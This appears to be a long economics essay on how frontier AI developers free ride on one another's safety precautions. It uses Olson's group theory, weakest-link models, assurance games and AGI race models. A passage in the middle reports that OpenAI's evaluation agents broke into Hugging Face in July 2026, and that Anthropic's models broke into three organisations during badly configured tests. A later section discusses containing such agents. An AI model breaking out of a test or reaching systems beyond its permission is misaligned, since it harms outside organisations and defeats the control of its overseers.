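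A leader also needs enough power to act on that concern. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and its founders can outvote the other shareholders. Thezvi doubts that this achieves much. He thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

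### What one developer's accident does to the others

The basic model assumed that a catastrophe would cost every developer L, whoever caused it. Suppose instead that each rival loses rL, where r is a fraction that can be negative if the rival gains. The loss that n developers would count together is then

V = L × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With three developers, V is 3L if r is 1, 2L if r is one half, and L if r is zero. When r is zero, there is no industry gap for an agreement to close. If r is negative, each developer's carelessness helps its rivals on balance, so together they would want less safety than they choose separately. The public gap remains in all these cases.

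Physical harm raises r, and it grows with the size of the disaster. A pandemic or a long failure of the power grid would hit the staff, data centres and customers of every developer. New regulation also spreads the loss, because legislators usually write rules for a whole industry, as they did after accidents in nuclear power and chemicals. A developer that already met the new standard would suffer less than the others and might gain. Other developers also lose trust if customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

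After an accident, customers who leave the developer responsible may switch to a rival. They are more likely to do so if they blame the company's carelessness than if they blame the technology. This applies only to accidents after which people still want AI, and in an extreme catastrophe no rival would profit from the new customers.

Anthropic's filing lists other companies' accidents as a risk to investors. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. It also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

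Here a developer states directly that r could be positive. The statement is weak evidence of r's size, because companies list every risk they might later be sued for omitting, and the passage gives neither a probability nor a sum. Anthropic also has no reason, in a section on risks, to mention customers it might gain from a rival's accident.

Anthropic's spending commitments make the warning more plausible. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, roughly equal to a year of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. A rival's accident that slowed demand across the industry could therefore hurt Anthropic badly even if it lost no market share to other developers.

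### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

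*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. According to the paper, markets would probably discipline companies less for such accidents than for faulty products, because the victims are not customers who can stop buying.

OpenAI's sales are consistent with that expectation. The Paypers, citing a Reuters source, reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the previous quarter, but thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI over those months, largely because of the quality of the two companies' models. These accounts give no sign of customers leaving OpenAI for a safer rival. They don't rule out some harm to OpenAI from the attack, though,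 because a popular new model could easily hide a modest loss of trust.

An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, is weak evidence that the attack harmed OpenAI's rivals. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) dates the start of the investigation to before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. The incident may have made the FTC more determined, but that is a guess.

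On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Any scrutiny it faced afterwards could therefore reflect its own accidents as well as OpenAI's. The official response most clearly tied to the Hugging Face attack was a Senate inquiry into OpenAI, which Axios reported in September. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. On this evidence, the attack harmed the responsible developer to some extent, but there is no firm sign that it harmed the others.

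Anthropic's stock market listing allows a cleaner test. The next time another developer has a serious accident, economists can compare the change in Anthropic's share price with that of the wider market in the hours after the news. An unusual fall would suggest that investors expect the accident to hurt the whole industry, while an unusual rise would suggest that they expect customers to switch to Anthropic.

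## Is free riding weaker because there are only a few frontier developers?

There are only about ten frontier developers, even counting the leading Chinese companies. In number, they are much closer to Hume's two neighbours with a meadow to drain than to his thousand. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained more precisely when a small group will provide itself with a public good. He argued that small numbers help but don't remove the problem. AI developers also differ from the groups he described in important ways.

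### Olson's condition

Write V for what a public good is worth to the whole group, F for the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C for the cost. The member gains by paying for the good alone if

F × V > C.

Bob met this condition when a clean courtyard was worth 160 to him, but not when it was worth 100.

Olson treated how much of the public good gets provided as a separate question. He answered it with the stopping rule from the worked example, where each of the three developers had an F of one third.

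Olson argued that larger groups do worse for three reasons. Each member usually gets a smaller fraction of the gain, a handful of members are less likely to gain enough between them to cover the cost, and organising everyone costs more. He also cited John James's finding that, in a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. That fits the theory, but James had not set out to test it, and a bank may simply prefer to give decisions to small committees.

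### What kind of group do developers form?

Olson described two kinds of group besides privileged ones, in which at least one member would provide the good alone. In an intermediate group, nobody would provide it alone, but there are few enough members that each notices whether the others contribute. Such a group may or may not get the good, and needs some coordination to get it. A latent group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes, and it doesn't get the good unless somebody changes the members' incentives.

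The same developers can form a privileged group for a cheap precaution and an intermediate group for an expensive one. Alphabet and Anthropic are together worth roughly $5 trillion, and Alphabet accounts for 70% of that. Suppose they were the only two developers, a catastrophe would wipe out both, and either could publish a safety method that cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The method would be worth about $3.5 billion to Alphabet and $1.5 billion to Anthropic.

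| Cost of the method | Who would pay for it alone | Type of group |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Either company | Privileged |
| $3 billion | Alphabet only | Privileged |
| $4 billion | Neither | Intermediate |

If the method cost $4 billion, it would still be worth paying for, because the two companies would gain $5 billion between them, but they would have to agree on how to split the cost. If OpenAI, Meta and xAI joined the group, Alphabet's share of the total gain would fall, but the method would still be worth $3.5 billion to Alphabet, so it would pay alone in the same cases as before. New members weaken a developer's incentive to pay only if they take over part of what it had at stake.

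Even a privileged group can fail to provide a public good. If the method cost $1 billion, each company might wait for the other to pay. Olson thought it unlikely that a group would make this mistake permanently, but a catastrophe could happen before the companies corrected it.

If the method cost $3 billion, Alphabet would pay for all of it and Anthropic would get 30% of the benefit without paying anything. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he didn't mean it as moral criticism, and suggested it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of NATO's burden. Alphabet could threaten to stop paying unless Anthropic contributed, but the threat would not be very credible, because Alphabet would lose more than twice as much as Anthropic in a catastrophe.

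The largest developer would therefore probably pay for some shared research on its own, but it could not eliminate the risk of catastrophe. On the risk curve from the worked example, Alphabet would spend about $4.7 billion on its own systems and leave a 0.03% risk, while Anthropic would spend $3.8 billion and leave a 0.07% risk. Neither could make the other's systems safer by spending more on its own systems. For the combined risk from all their systems, developers are an intermediate group at best.

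Frontier developers count as an intermediate group only if they can notice what the others do, which depends on information as well as numbers. Rivals can see a developer delay a launch, but they can't easily see it cut testing from six weeks to two. When precautions are hidden, developers can't respond to a rival that contributes less, so they lose one of the main advantages of a small group. Olson noted that a group can help by publicising who has contributed.

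A group can also use what Olson called selective incentives, which reward only contributors or punish only those who fail to contribute. Developers might, for instance, share reports of attempted break-ins only with companies that supply their own. The audits in the White House Accord could make its signatories' precautions easier to observe. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties for companies that do less than they promised.

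The public is a latent group. Eight billion people would benefit from safer AI, but hardly any of them could noticeably reduce the risk alone. Having few developers can narrow the industry gap but not the public gap. Closing the public gap usually takes a government, which can make everyone contribute through taxes or impose rules on the developers.

### Rivals and partners at the same time

Companies that share a market usually want fewer competitors. Olson called them an exclusive group because the benefit they share is limited. At a given high price, customers will buy only so much, so each sale one firm makes leaves less for the others. An inclusive group shares a benefit that can grow with its membership, so it welcomes newcomers. The same firms can form both kinds of group. Manufacturers who want to keep their prices up would be glad to see some competitors leave the industry, but when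 they lobby for a tariff they want all the support they can get.

AI developers are an exclusive group when they compete for customers or try to reach some capability first, but an inclusive group when they look for ways to prevent a catastrophe, because a newcomer's research can help them all.

Size also matters in exclusive groups. If a 1% cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4%, a firm gains from making that cut only if it produces at least a quarter of the output. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a 1% cut would have to raise the price by 1,000% for any of them to gain from making it. A large developer likewise gets more of the benefit of its own restraint than a small one.

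The two kinds of group also differ in how many members have to join an agreement. In an inclusive group, a few members can usually stay out without spoiling the result for the rest. Olson argued that in an exclusive group nearly everyone has to join, because one firm outside the agreement can take whatever the others give up. An agreement to slow down has this problem, because if four out of five developers delayed their next models, the fifth could win their customers and demand large concessions for joining.

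A new developer differs from the usual new member of an inclusive group because, although it may contribute to safety research, it also adds systems that could cause a catastrophe. Existing developers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to want fewer rivals. This makes their motives hard to judge when they support licensing rules, because a rule that kept out careless companies would also protect existing developers' profits.

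### Dividing the same stake among more developers

To isolate the effect of numbers, keep the risk curve from the worked example and suppose that the industry has $3,000 billion at stake in total, which N equal developers divide between them. Each has 3,000/N to lose, so it stops spending when the remaining risk from its own systems is N/3,000. The total risk from all N developers is then

N × (N/3,000) = N²/3,000.

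| Developers | Stake of each ($ billion) | Spending by each ($ billion) | Spending by all ($ billion) | Total risk if they act separately | Total risk if they act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.033% | 0.033% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 500 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Developers that act together count the whole $3,000 billion, however many of them there are. The last column therefore shows only the effect of having more companies whose systems could fail, and six developers create six times the risk of one. When six developers act separately, each also has a sixth as much to lose as a single company would, so it leaves six times as much risk in its own systems. The two effects multiply, so together the six create 36 times the risk of one.

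Total safety spending rises from $4.5 billion to $16.2 billion at the same time, so anyone judging the industry by its combined safety budget would conclude that it had become more careful.

Entry raises risk less if newcomers add to the total amount at stake. Suppose three more developers joined the original three, each with another $1,000 billion to lose. The original three would spend as much as before, and total risk would double to 0.6% instead of quadrupling to 1.2%. The real effect of entry is probably between these cases, since a new developer takes some customers from its rivals and attracts others who were not using AI before.

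When precautions protect against only one company's systems, unequal stakes increase the total risk. Olson expected unequal groups to do better than equal ones, because a member with a large share is more likely to pay for the shared good alone. If one developer had $2,000 billion at stake and two others had $500 billion each, the total risk would be 0.45%, against 0.3% with equal stakes. The large developer would take more care than it would with equal stakes, but not enough to make up for the weaker incentives of the two smaller ones. A company with only $50 billion to lose would spend about $0.4 billion and leave a 2% risk, which is more than the risk from all the others combined.

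Merging every developer into one would remove the industry gap but not the public gap. The figures also depend on how quickly risk falls as safety spending rises. If doubling the spending halved the risk, total risk would rise with N to the power of 1.5, and six developers would create about 15 times the risk of one instead of 36 times.

### Why some economists expect larger groups to do better

Chamberlin (1974) and McGuire (1974) argued that when a good is purely public, each member of a larger group contributes less but the group as a whole provides more. A newcomer adds resources without reducing anyone else's share, as it would if members had to divide a prize. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, call this view the common wisdom but note that its early proponents did not prove it formally.

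Esteban and Ray argue that larger groups can do better even when the prize is private. In their model, several groups lobby for competing outcomes, and each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the one before, so many people doing a little can achieve more than a few people doing a lot. If the marginal cost of effort rises at least in proportion to effort, larger groups are more likely to win even if the prize is entirely private. If it rises more slowly, they are still more likely to win if enough of the prize is public.

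Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, trace the disagreement to whether the good's cost rises with the number who share it. If it does, larger groups act less often. If the cost hardly rises, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few members with both the interest and the means to pay.

Protecting another billion people from an AI catastrophe would cost nothing extra, but a sixth developer would have to take a new set of precautions for its own systems. The obstacle is therefore the number of developers rather than the number of beneficiaries in itself. In the table, spending per developer falls and total spending rises, which is consistent with Chamberlin and McGuire's argument about contributions. The outcome still gets worse because the amount of protection needed grows with the number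 of developers.

Published safety research fits their argument better, because one company's findings can add to knowledge that all can use. Rising costs may also help. If a company's tenth safety team achieves less than its first, ten teams at ten companies could achieve more than ten at one. But companies that recruit from the same small pool of specialists would bid up one another's costs and lose some of this advantage.

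### Experiments with groups of 4 to 100

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, students divided tokens between a private account, which paid them 1 cent per token, and a group account, which paid every member. The researchers varied the marginal per capita return, or what each member gets from a token in the group account as a fraction of what it would earn in a private account.

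At a return of 0.3, a student who contributed a token gave up 1 cent and got 0.3 cents back, so the student would earn most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. The group would earn most if everybody contributed everything, because each token paid out a total of 1.2 cents in a group of 4 and 30 cents in a group of 100.

Large groups are expensive to pay and hard to fit into a laboratory, so in 77 of the experiments Isaac and colleagues let each round last several days and rewarded students with up to three extra points on their final grade. They counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing, which made free riding easier.

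Groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of 4 and 10 did, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson's theory. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, larger groups did better when the return was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when it was 0.75.

*Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* (Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, 2016) found a similar effect outside the student population. Its participants were 1,110 members of the general public, who played over the internet in groups of 10, 40 and 100. According to the published description of the data, groups of 100 were 10% more efficient than groups of 10, and groups of 40 were 6% more efficient than groups of 10. The difference emerged as people repeated the game, because contributors in the larger groups gave more.

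These results are good evidence against the general claim that people cooperate less in larger groups, but weaker evidence about frontier developers. When Isaac and colleagues compared groups of different sizes at the same return, each token contributed produced a far larger total benefit in the larger group, which may be why people gave more. That situation resembles new developers entering with their own stakes, whereas dividing a fixed stake among more developers lowers the return to each. In earlier experiments with groups of 4 and 10, reported in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), Isaac and Walker found that larger groups free rode more when the return fell as the group grew, but they found no sign that group size alone increased free riding when the return stayed the same.

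Students in these games could fail to help, but they could not cause a disaster, and contributing did not help other students overtake them. Adding a developer therefore carries risks that adding a student did not.

Field evidence is also mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents monitor community forests. Medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones, but with so few villages, other differences between them could explain this. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, offer one reason a medium size might work best. In their model, members interact repeatedly and are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute, so an extra member can help a small group but hurt a large one.

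### Racing for something with a negative expected value

Frontier developers also compete to be first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it slows the firm down and makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

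In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same total resources among more firms, which they call fragmentation, leads the firms together to put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Firms in this model neglect safety because they are trying to outpace one another, whereas developers in the table neglected it because each had less to lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise finds that, under certain conditions, having more developers makes each one race harder.

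Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, achieving AGI has a negative expected value and the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so once others are racing, the firm may as well try to win.

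An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Four equally matched firms are racing, and there is a 60% chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. If it doesn't, the winner earns 1,000. The value of AGI to the winner is

0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −200,

so all four would prefer that nobody built it. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 100, and an expected loss of 600 from a catastrophe, so on balance it expects to lose 500. A firm that quits expects to lose the full 600. It therefore stays, unless its departure would make the race much safer. If quitting cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to below 50%, the firm would do better to leave. One firm's departure is more likely to have such a large effect when there are few firms, so small numbers can help here as well.

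The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, they make a catastrophe more likely. A government that restricted computing power without knowing whether the number of firms was above the critical number could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

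Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious publicly funded project can all improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If one firm could credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and every firm could be better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm could have this motive and also want to keep new competitors out.

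The fragmentation result applies to a fixed pool of resources, and the real pool has grown. Anthropic's stock market listing, for instance, probably brought in some money that would not otherwise have gone to its rivals. A newcomer that attracts new investment increases what the industry can spend on safety as well as on speed, so we cannot tell how much the risk rises from the number of firms alone. Whether today's industry is above the critical number also depends on how valuable AGI would be to the winner and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and developers disagree widely about both.

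## Do precautions add up, or does safety depend on the least careful developer?

How much one developer's precautions achieve depends on how they combine with everyone else's. Families building a defensive wall around a city could combine their work in three ways. If they all work on the whole wall together, its strength depends on their total work. If each family builds its own stretch, attackers will climb over the lowest one. If each family builds a complete ring around the city, only the highest ring matters. Economists call these cases sum, weakest link and best shot. The example comes from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983).

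### Who free rides

When precautions add up, they work like stones in a shared wall, where each stone adds the same strength whoever lays it. Suppose one family would lay 100 stones if it were building alone, and its neighbour would lay 60. Once the first family has laid 100, the neighbour already has more wall than it would have built alone, so it lays none. In Varian's model, the family with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Such precautions are substitutes, because the more others take, the less your own are worth.

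In the best-shot case, one family also does all the work, because a second, lower ring adds no protection. The danger is that each family waits for another to build, or that two families build rings when the city needs only one.

With a weakest link, a family that skimps on its section of the wall weakens its own protection. It also gains nothing by building higher than the lowest section elsewhere, so it matches that height unless it prefers a lower wall. These precautions are complements, because each family's building is worth more when the others build more. Nobody free rides, but the wall can still be too low. If each family expects the others to build one metre, they may all build only one metre. The families can settle at any height up to the one preferred by the family that gains least per unit of cost. If they are identical, the highest of these is also the height they would choose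 jointly. Settling there would leave no industry gap, but the families would still ignore the interests of anyone outside the city.

Moving first also has opposite effects in the two cases. When contributions add up, a family may announce early that it will build nothing, leaving the work to a neighbour that wants a lower wall. With a weakest link, the family that builds first can choose a good height and expect the others to match it.

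In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three cases with players who moved in turn. As the theory predicts, players free rode least with a weakest link and most with a best shot.

### Which precautions work in which way

Alignment methods train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. If one developer published a method that worked on everyone's models, a rival that discovered it a month later would add nothing, so the discovery would be a best-shot good, which depends only on the most successful effort. Most research is less decisive, and one team's partial result helps the next team, so contributions come closer to adding up. In either case, a developer can leave the discovery to others, but it still has to apply the method to its own models and check that it worked.

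Protecting model weights is closer to a weakest-link problem. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Criminals who need a model that can help with an attack will probably steal the least protected one that is good enough. Poor security at a developer does not add to this risk if its models are too weak to help.

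Better security can also send thieves elsewhere. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models defenders whose precautions make an attack less likely to spread to other defenders but more likely to start with one of them. When the defenders' assets are only loosely connected, dividing them among more defenders tends to produce too much security, since each wants to be a less attractive target than the rest. AI developers have less reason to compete in this way than neighbours buying burglar alarms, because a thief who steals one developer's model might cause a catastrophe that harms the others too.

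*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats slowing down as a weakest-link problem because it assumes the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has got. A firm that is already behind therefore does not make anyone safer by slowing down further.

Containment means keeping AI agents under test from reaching systems outside the test. Better containment at Anthropic or Google would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. But it would still have reduced the overall risk, because Anthropic's and Google's agents might escape too. Containment is a milder case than a weakest-link good, for which only the worst precautions matter. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker link" for a broader class of goods, with the weakest link as the extreme case.

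### When everyone survives only if nobody fails

Suppose that any developer's catastrophe would destroy all the developers, and that p_i is the probability that developer i causes one. If their failures are independent, the chance that everyone survives is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

A developer with L to lose that reduces its own probability from p to zero therefore gains

L × p × (the chance that no other developer causes a catastrophe).

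A rival's carelessness makes the last term smaller. Precautions are then complements, since there is less point in protecting a company that somebody else is likely to destroy. (Whether they are complements or substitutes also affects how a developer responds to safety work funded by outsiders.)

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) develops this kind of model for airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens only the bags it checks in itself remains exposed to bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had travelled from Malta to the aircraft through Frankfurt and London. The more dangerous other airlines' bags are, the less an airline gains from screening its own.

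An AI catastrophe is more like Kunreuther and Heal's example of a computer virus than a bomb that can destroy only one aircraft. A virus can infect all the machines on a network, whatever precautions their owners took against outside attacks. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one more falls towards zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous specialist who similarly said that reckless development at any AI developer threatens the employees of all the others.

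### Two developers

Suppose two developers each have 100 at stake. A careless developer causes a disaster with probability 0.4, and a careful one never does. If either causes a disaster, both lose the full 100. If both are careless, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Taking care raises the chance of survival from 60% to 100% if a developer's rival is careful, a gain worth 40, but only from 36% to 60% if the rival is careless, a gain worth 24. The outcome depends on how the cost of care compares with these two gains.

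| Cost of care | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 24 | Each is careful whatever the other does |
| 24 to 40 | Each is careful if it expects the other to be, and careless otherwise |
| 40 to 64 | Each is careless whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both were careful |
| Above 64 | Each is careless, and care would not pay even if they decided jointly |

If precautions cost each developer between 24 and 40, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to take precautions if it expects the other to. If they cost between 40 and 64, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The upper limit of 64 is the difference between the 100 each keeps if both are careful and the 36 each can expect if neither is. That figure leaves out the public's losses.

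The next table gives each developer's expected payoff at a cost from each of these two ranges.

| Choices | Care costs 30 | Care costs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 70 each | 55 each |
| Only one careful | 30 for the careful developer, 60 for the careless one | 15 for the careful developer, 60 for the careless one |
| Neither careful | 36 each | 36 each |

If care costs 30 and both developers are careful, neither would become careless alone, because its payoff would fall from 70 to 60. But if both are careless, neither would become careful alone, because its payoff would fall from 36 to 30. Both could therefore remain careless even though each would be 34 better off if both changed. At this cost, a developer should take care if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will. If care cost 38, that chance would have to be more than 87.5%. Public evidence that a rival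 takes care can therefore change a developer's decision without any reward or penalty.

If one developer visibly commits to care first, the other will follow if care costs 30 but not if it costs 45. At 45, the follower would get 55 by being careful and 60 by being careless, and its carelessness would leave the committed developer with 15. The committed developer would need another way to deter carelessness, such as threatening to respond in later rounds.

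Kunreuther and Heal also consider fines for agents that take no precautions. If precautions cost 45, a fine of just over 5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because each developer would then prefer to be careful if the other was. The developers might still be careless if they distrusted each other. A fine of just over 21 would make each of them careful whatever it expected the other to do.

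*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar middle range when the risk varies instead of the cost of care. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. When the risk is high, holding back is the only one. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about how people respond to a careless rival. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more up front but increased the player's own risk of a setback. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Because that risk was private, an opponent's recklessness did not make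 a player's own care less valuable, whereas in Kunreuther and Heal's model it does. Players may have been copying their opponent or trying not to fall behind. The data did not support the study's preregistered hypotheses.

### How dangerous must a rival be?

The probability of 0.4 is high, and the assurance range depends heavily on it. If a careless developer caused a disaster with probability 0.03, care would be worth 3 when the other developer was careful and 2.91 when it was careless. The cost of care would hardly ever fall between those two values, so each developer could almost ignore what the other did. In the earlier worked example, where each of three developers left a risk of 0.1%, the risk from the other two reduced the value of each developer's care by only 0.2%, so adding the probabilities was accurate enough.

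*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses much larger probabilities in its scenario, putting the combined chance of catastrophe from three developers racing at full speed at between 25% and 75%. It presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates. If the three were equally dangerous, the risk from two of them would reduce the value of the third's care by 17% at the lower figure and 60% at the higher one. A developer therefore has much less reason to be careful if it believes its rivals are very dangerous. A developer that thinks the whole industry is fairly safe can't use its rivals' risk to justify carelessness, though it may see little need for care anyway.

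Developers with safety rules still face this problem. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. It criticises the framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities, for using competition as a reason to tolerate more danger. A developer might relax its rules to keep up with rivals, or because its own precautions now protected it less.

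From the public's point of view, that is a weak reason to relax. In the two-developer example, a developer with a careless rival would not pay 30 for care worth only 24 to it, but the same care would still be well worth 30 counting the public's losses.

### How one developer can bring the others along

In an assurance game, one developer's change can lead others to change too. Suppose three developers each have 100 at stake. Each careless developer independently causes a disaster with probability 0.4, and careful ones cause none. Care is worth 14.4 to a developer if both rivals are careless, 24 if one is and 40 if neither is. It costs A 35, B 20 and C 30, so if all three start out careless, none gains by changing alone. But if A becomes careful anyway, B gains by following, and then C does too. Care is then worth 40 to A, so A gains by staying careful.

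If all three start out careless, none of them will become careful alone. Suppose a government pays C to be careful. Care is then worth 24 to B, more than it costs, so B becomes careful too. With B and C both careful, care is worth 40 to A, so A does the same. C would now stay careful without the payment, because care is worth 40 to it as well.

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) calls this kind of shift tipping, or cascading when the agents follow one after another. The developer that needs the smallest payment can be the wrong one to pay. The payment to C has to exceed 15.6, the difference between what care costs C and what it is worth to C when C acts alone. B would need only a little over 5.6, but no other developer would follow, because care would then be worth 24 to each of them and would cost them more than that.

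In Heal and Kunreuther's example, two airlines could each screen luggage at a cost of 85, while a third is much more likely to pass on a bomb. If the third airline doesn't screen, each of the others gains at most 75 from screening. Once it does, each gains at least 90, so both start screening. When each agent is equally likely to harm any of the others, Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest group able to tip the rest into taking precautions consists of the agents that endanger others most. A safety pledge by a developer that everyone already considers careful would therefore do little to tip the industry, because it would hardly change rivals' expectations.

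### When some developers never join

If care costs C 50 instead of 30, C stays careless whatever the others do, because care is never worth more than 40 to it. With C careless, care is worth at most 24 to A, less than its cost of 35, so A is careless too. With both rivals careless, care is worth only 14.4 to B, less than its cost of 20, so B is also careless. C's carelessness therefore makes all three careless, although their combined expected payoff would be 195 if all were careful and is only about 65 when none are.

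Heal and Kunreuther say that tipping can work in such cases only if an outside intervention, such as a tax, changes the holdouts' behaviour. In this example, a fine of just over 10 would keep C careful once the others were, but making C go first would take a fine of more than 35.6. A developer outside a government's reach could prevent the change even if every company within its reach was willing to be careful.

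Airlines have another way to deal with holdouts. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that their trade association could require screening, and that its members could refuse bags from any airline that didn't comply. Refusing the bags would protect the members immediately, and the careless airline might lose its customers. AI developers could refuse to share research with a careless rival or sell it services, but that would not protect them if the rival caused a catastrophe.

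Holdouts do less to discourage others from being careful when care requires little sacrifice. If being careful reduced B's payoff by only 10, it would be worthwhile for B even if both rivals were careless. B would remove its own contribution to the risk, raising the chance that everyone survived from about 22% to 36%, though the industry would still be dangerous.

If one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, but by less. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three developers racing one another each put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable. If one of them adopts the much slower pace that would be best for the three jointly, its rivals cut their share only to 35%. The single developer's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

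Rivals might also respond to one developer's restraint by going faster. In the model, when all the developers are moving at nearly the same pace, rivals slow down a little if the prize for leading is large compared with what each would earn anyway, and speed up if the prize is smaller.

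## Do developers free ride on each other's safety research and testing?

Developers use each other's safety research, and because a published method is non-rival, the public gains most when every developer that can use it does. A developer that uses another's research is free riding only if it does less of its own because it expects to use somebody else's. That is much harder to observe than the use itself.

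### What the inventor gets

In the worked example, a catastrophe cost each of three developers $1,000 billion and the whole world $100,000 billion. Suppose one of them invents a training method that cuts a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Each developer that adopts it reduces the expected loss by $100 million for every developer and by $10 billion for the world. If all three adopt it, the inventor gains $300 million and the world gains $30 billion.

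The inventor would therefore pay up to $300 million for the research, but it would prefer that a rival pay, because it would then get the same benefit for free. As in the best-shot case, all three might wait for one of the others to pay.

Once the method exists, even a selfish inventor has a reason to publish it, since $200 million of the inventor's gain comes from rivals using it. That reason is weaker if the method also improves the product. Suppose it earns the inventor an extra $50 million a month until rivals copy it. If secrecy would delay copying by more than four months, the inventor does better by not publishing. Commercial value therefore makes a developer more willing to do the research but less willing to share it.

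### Safety methods that improve the product

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, to train systems towards goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The main model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions, which customers will pay for.

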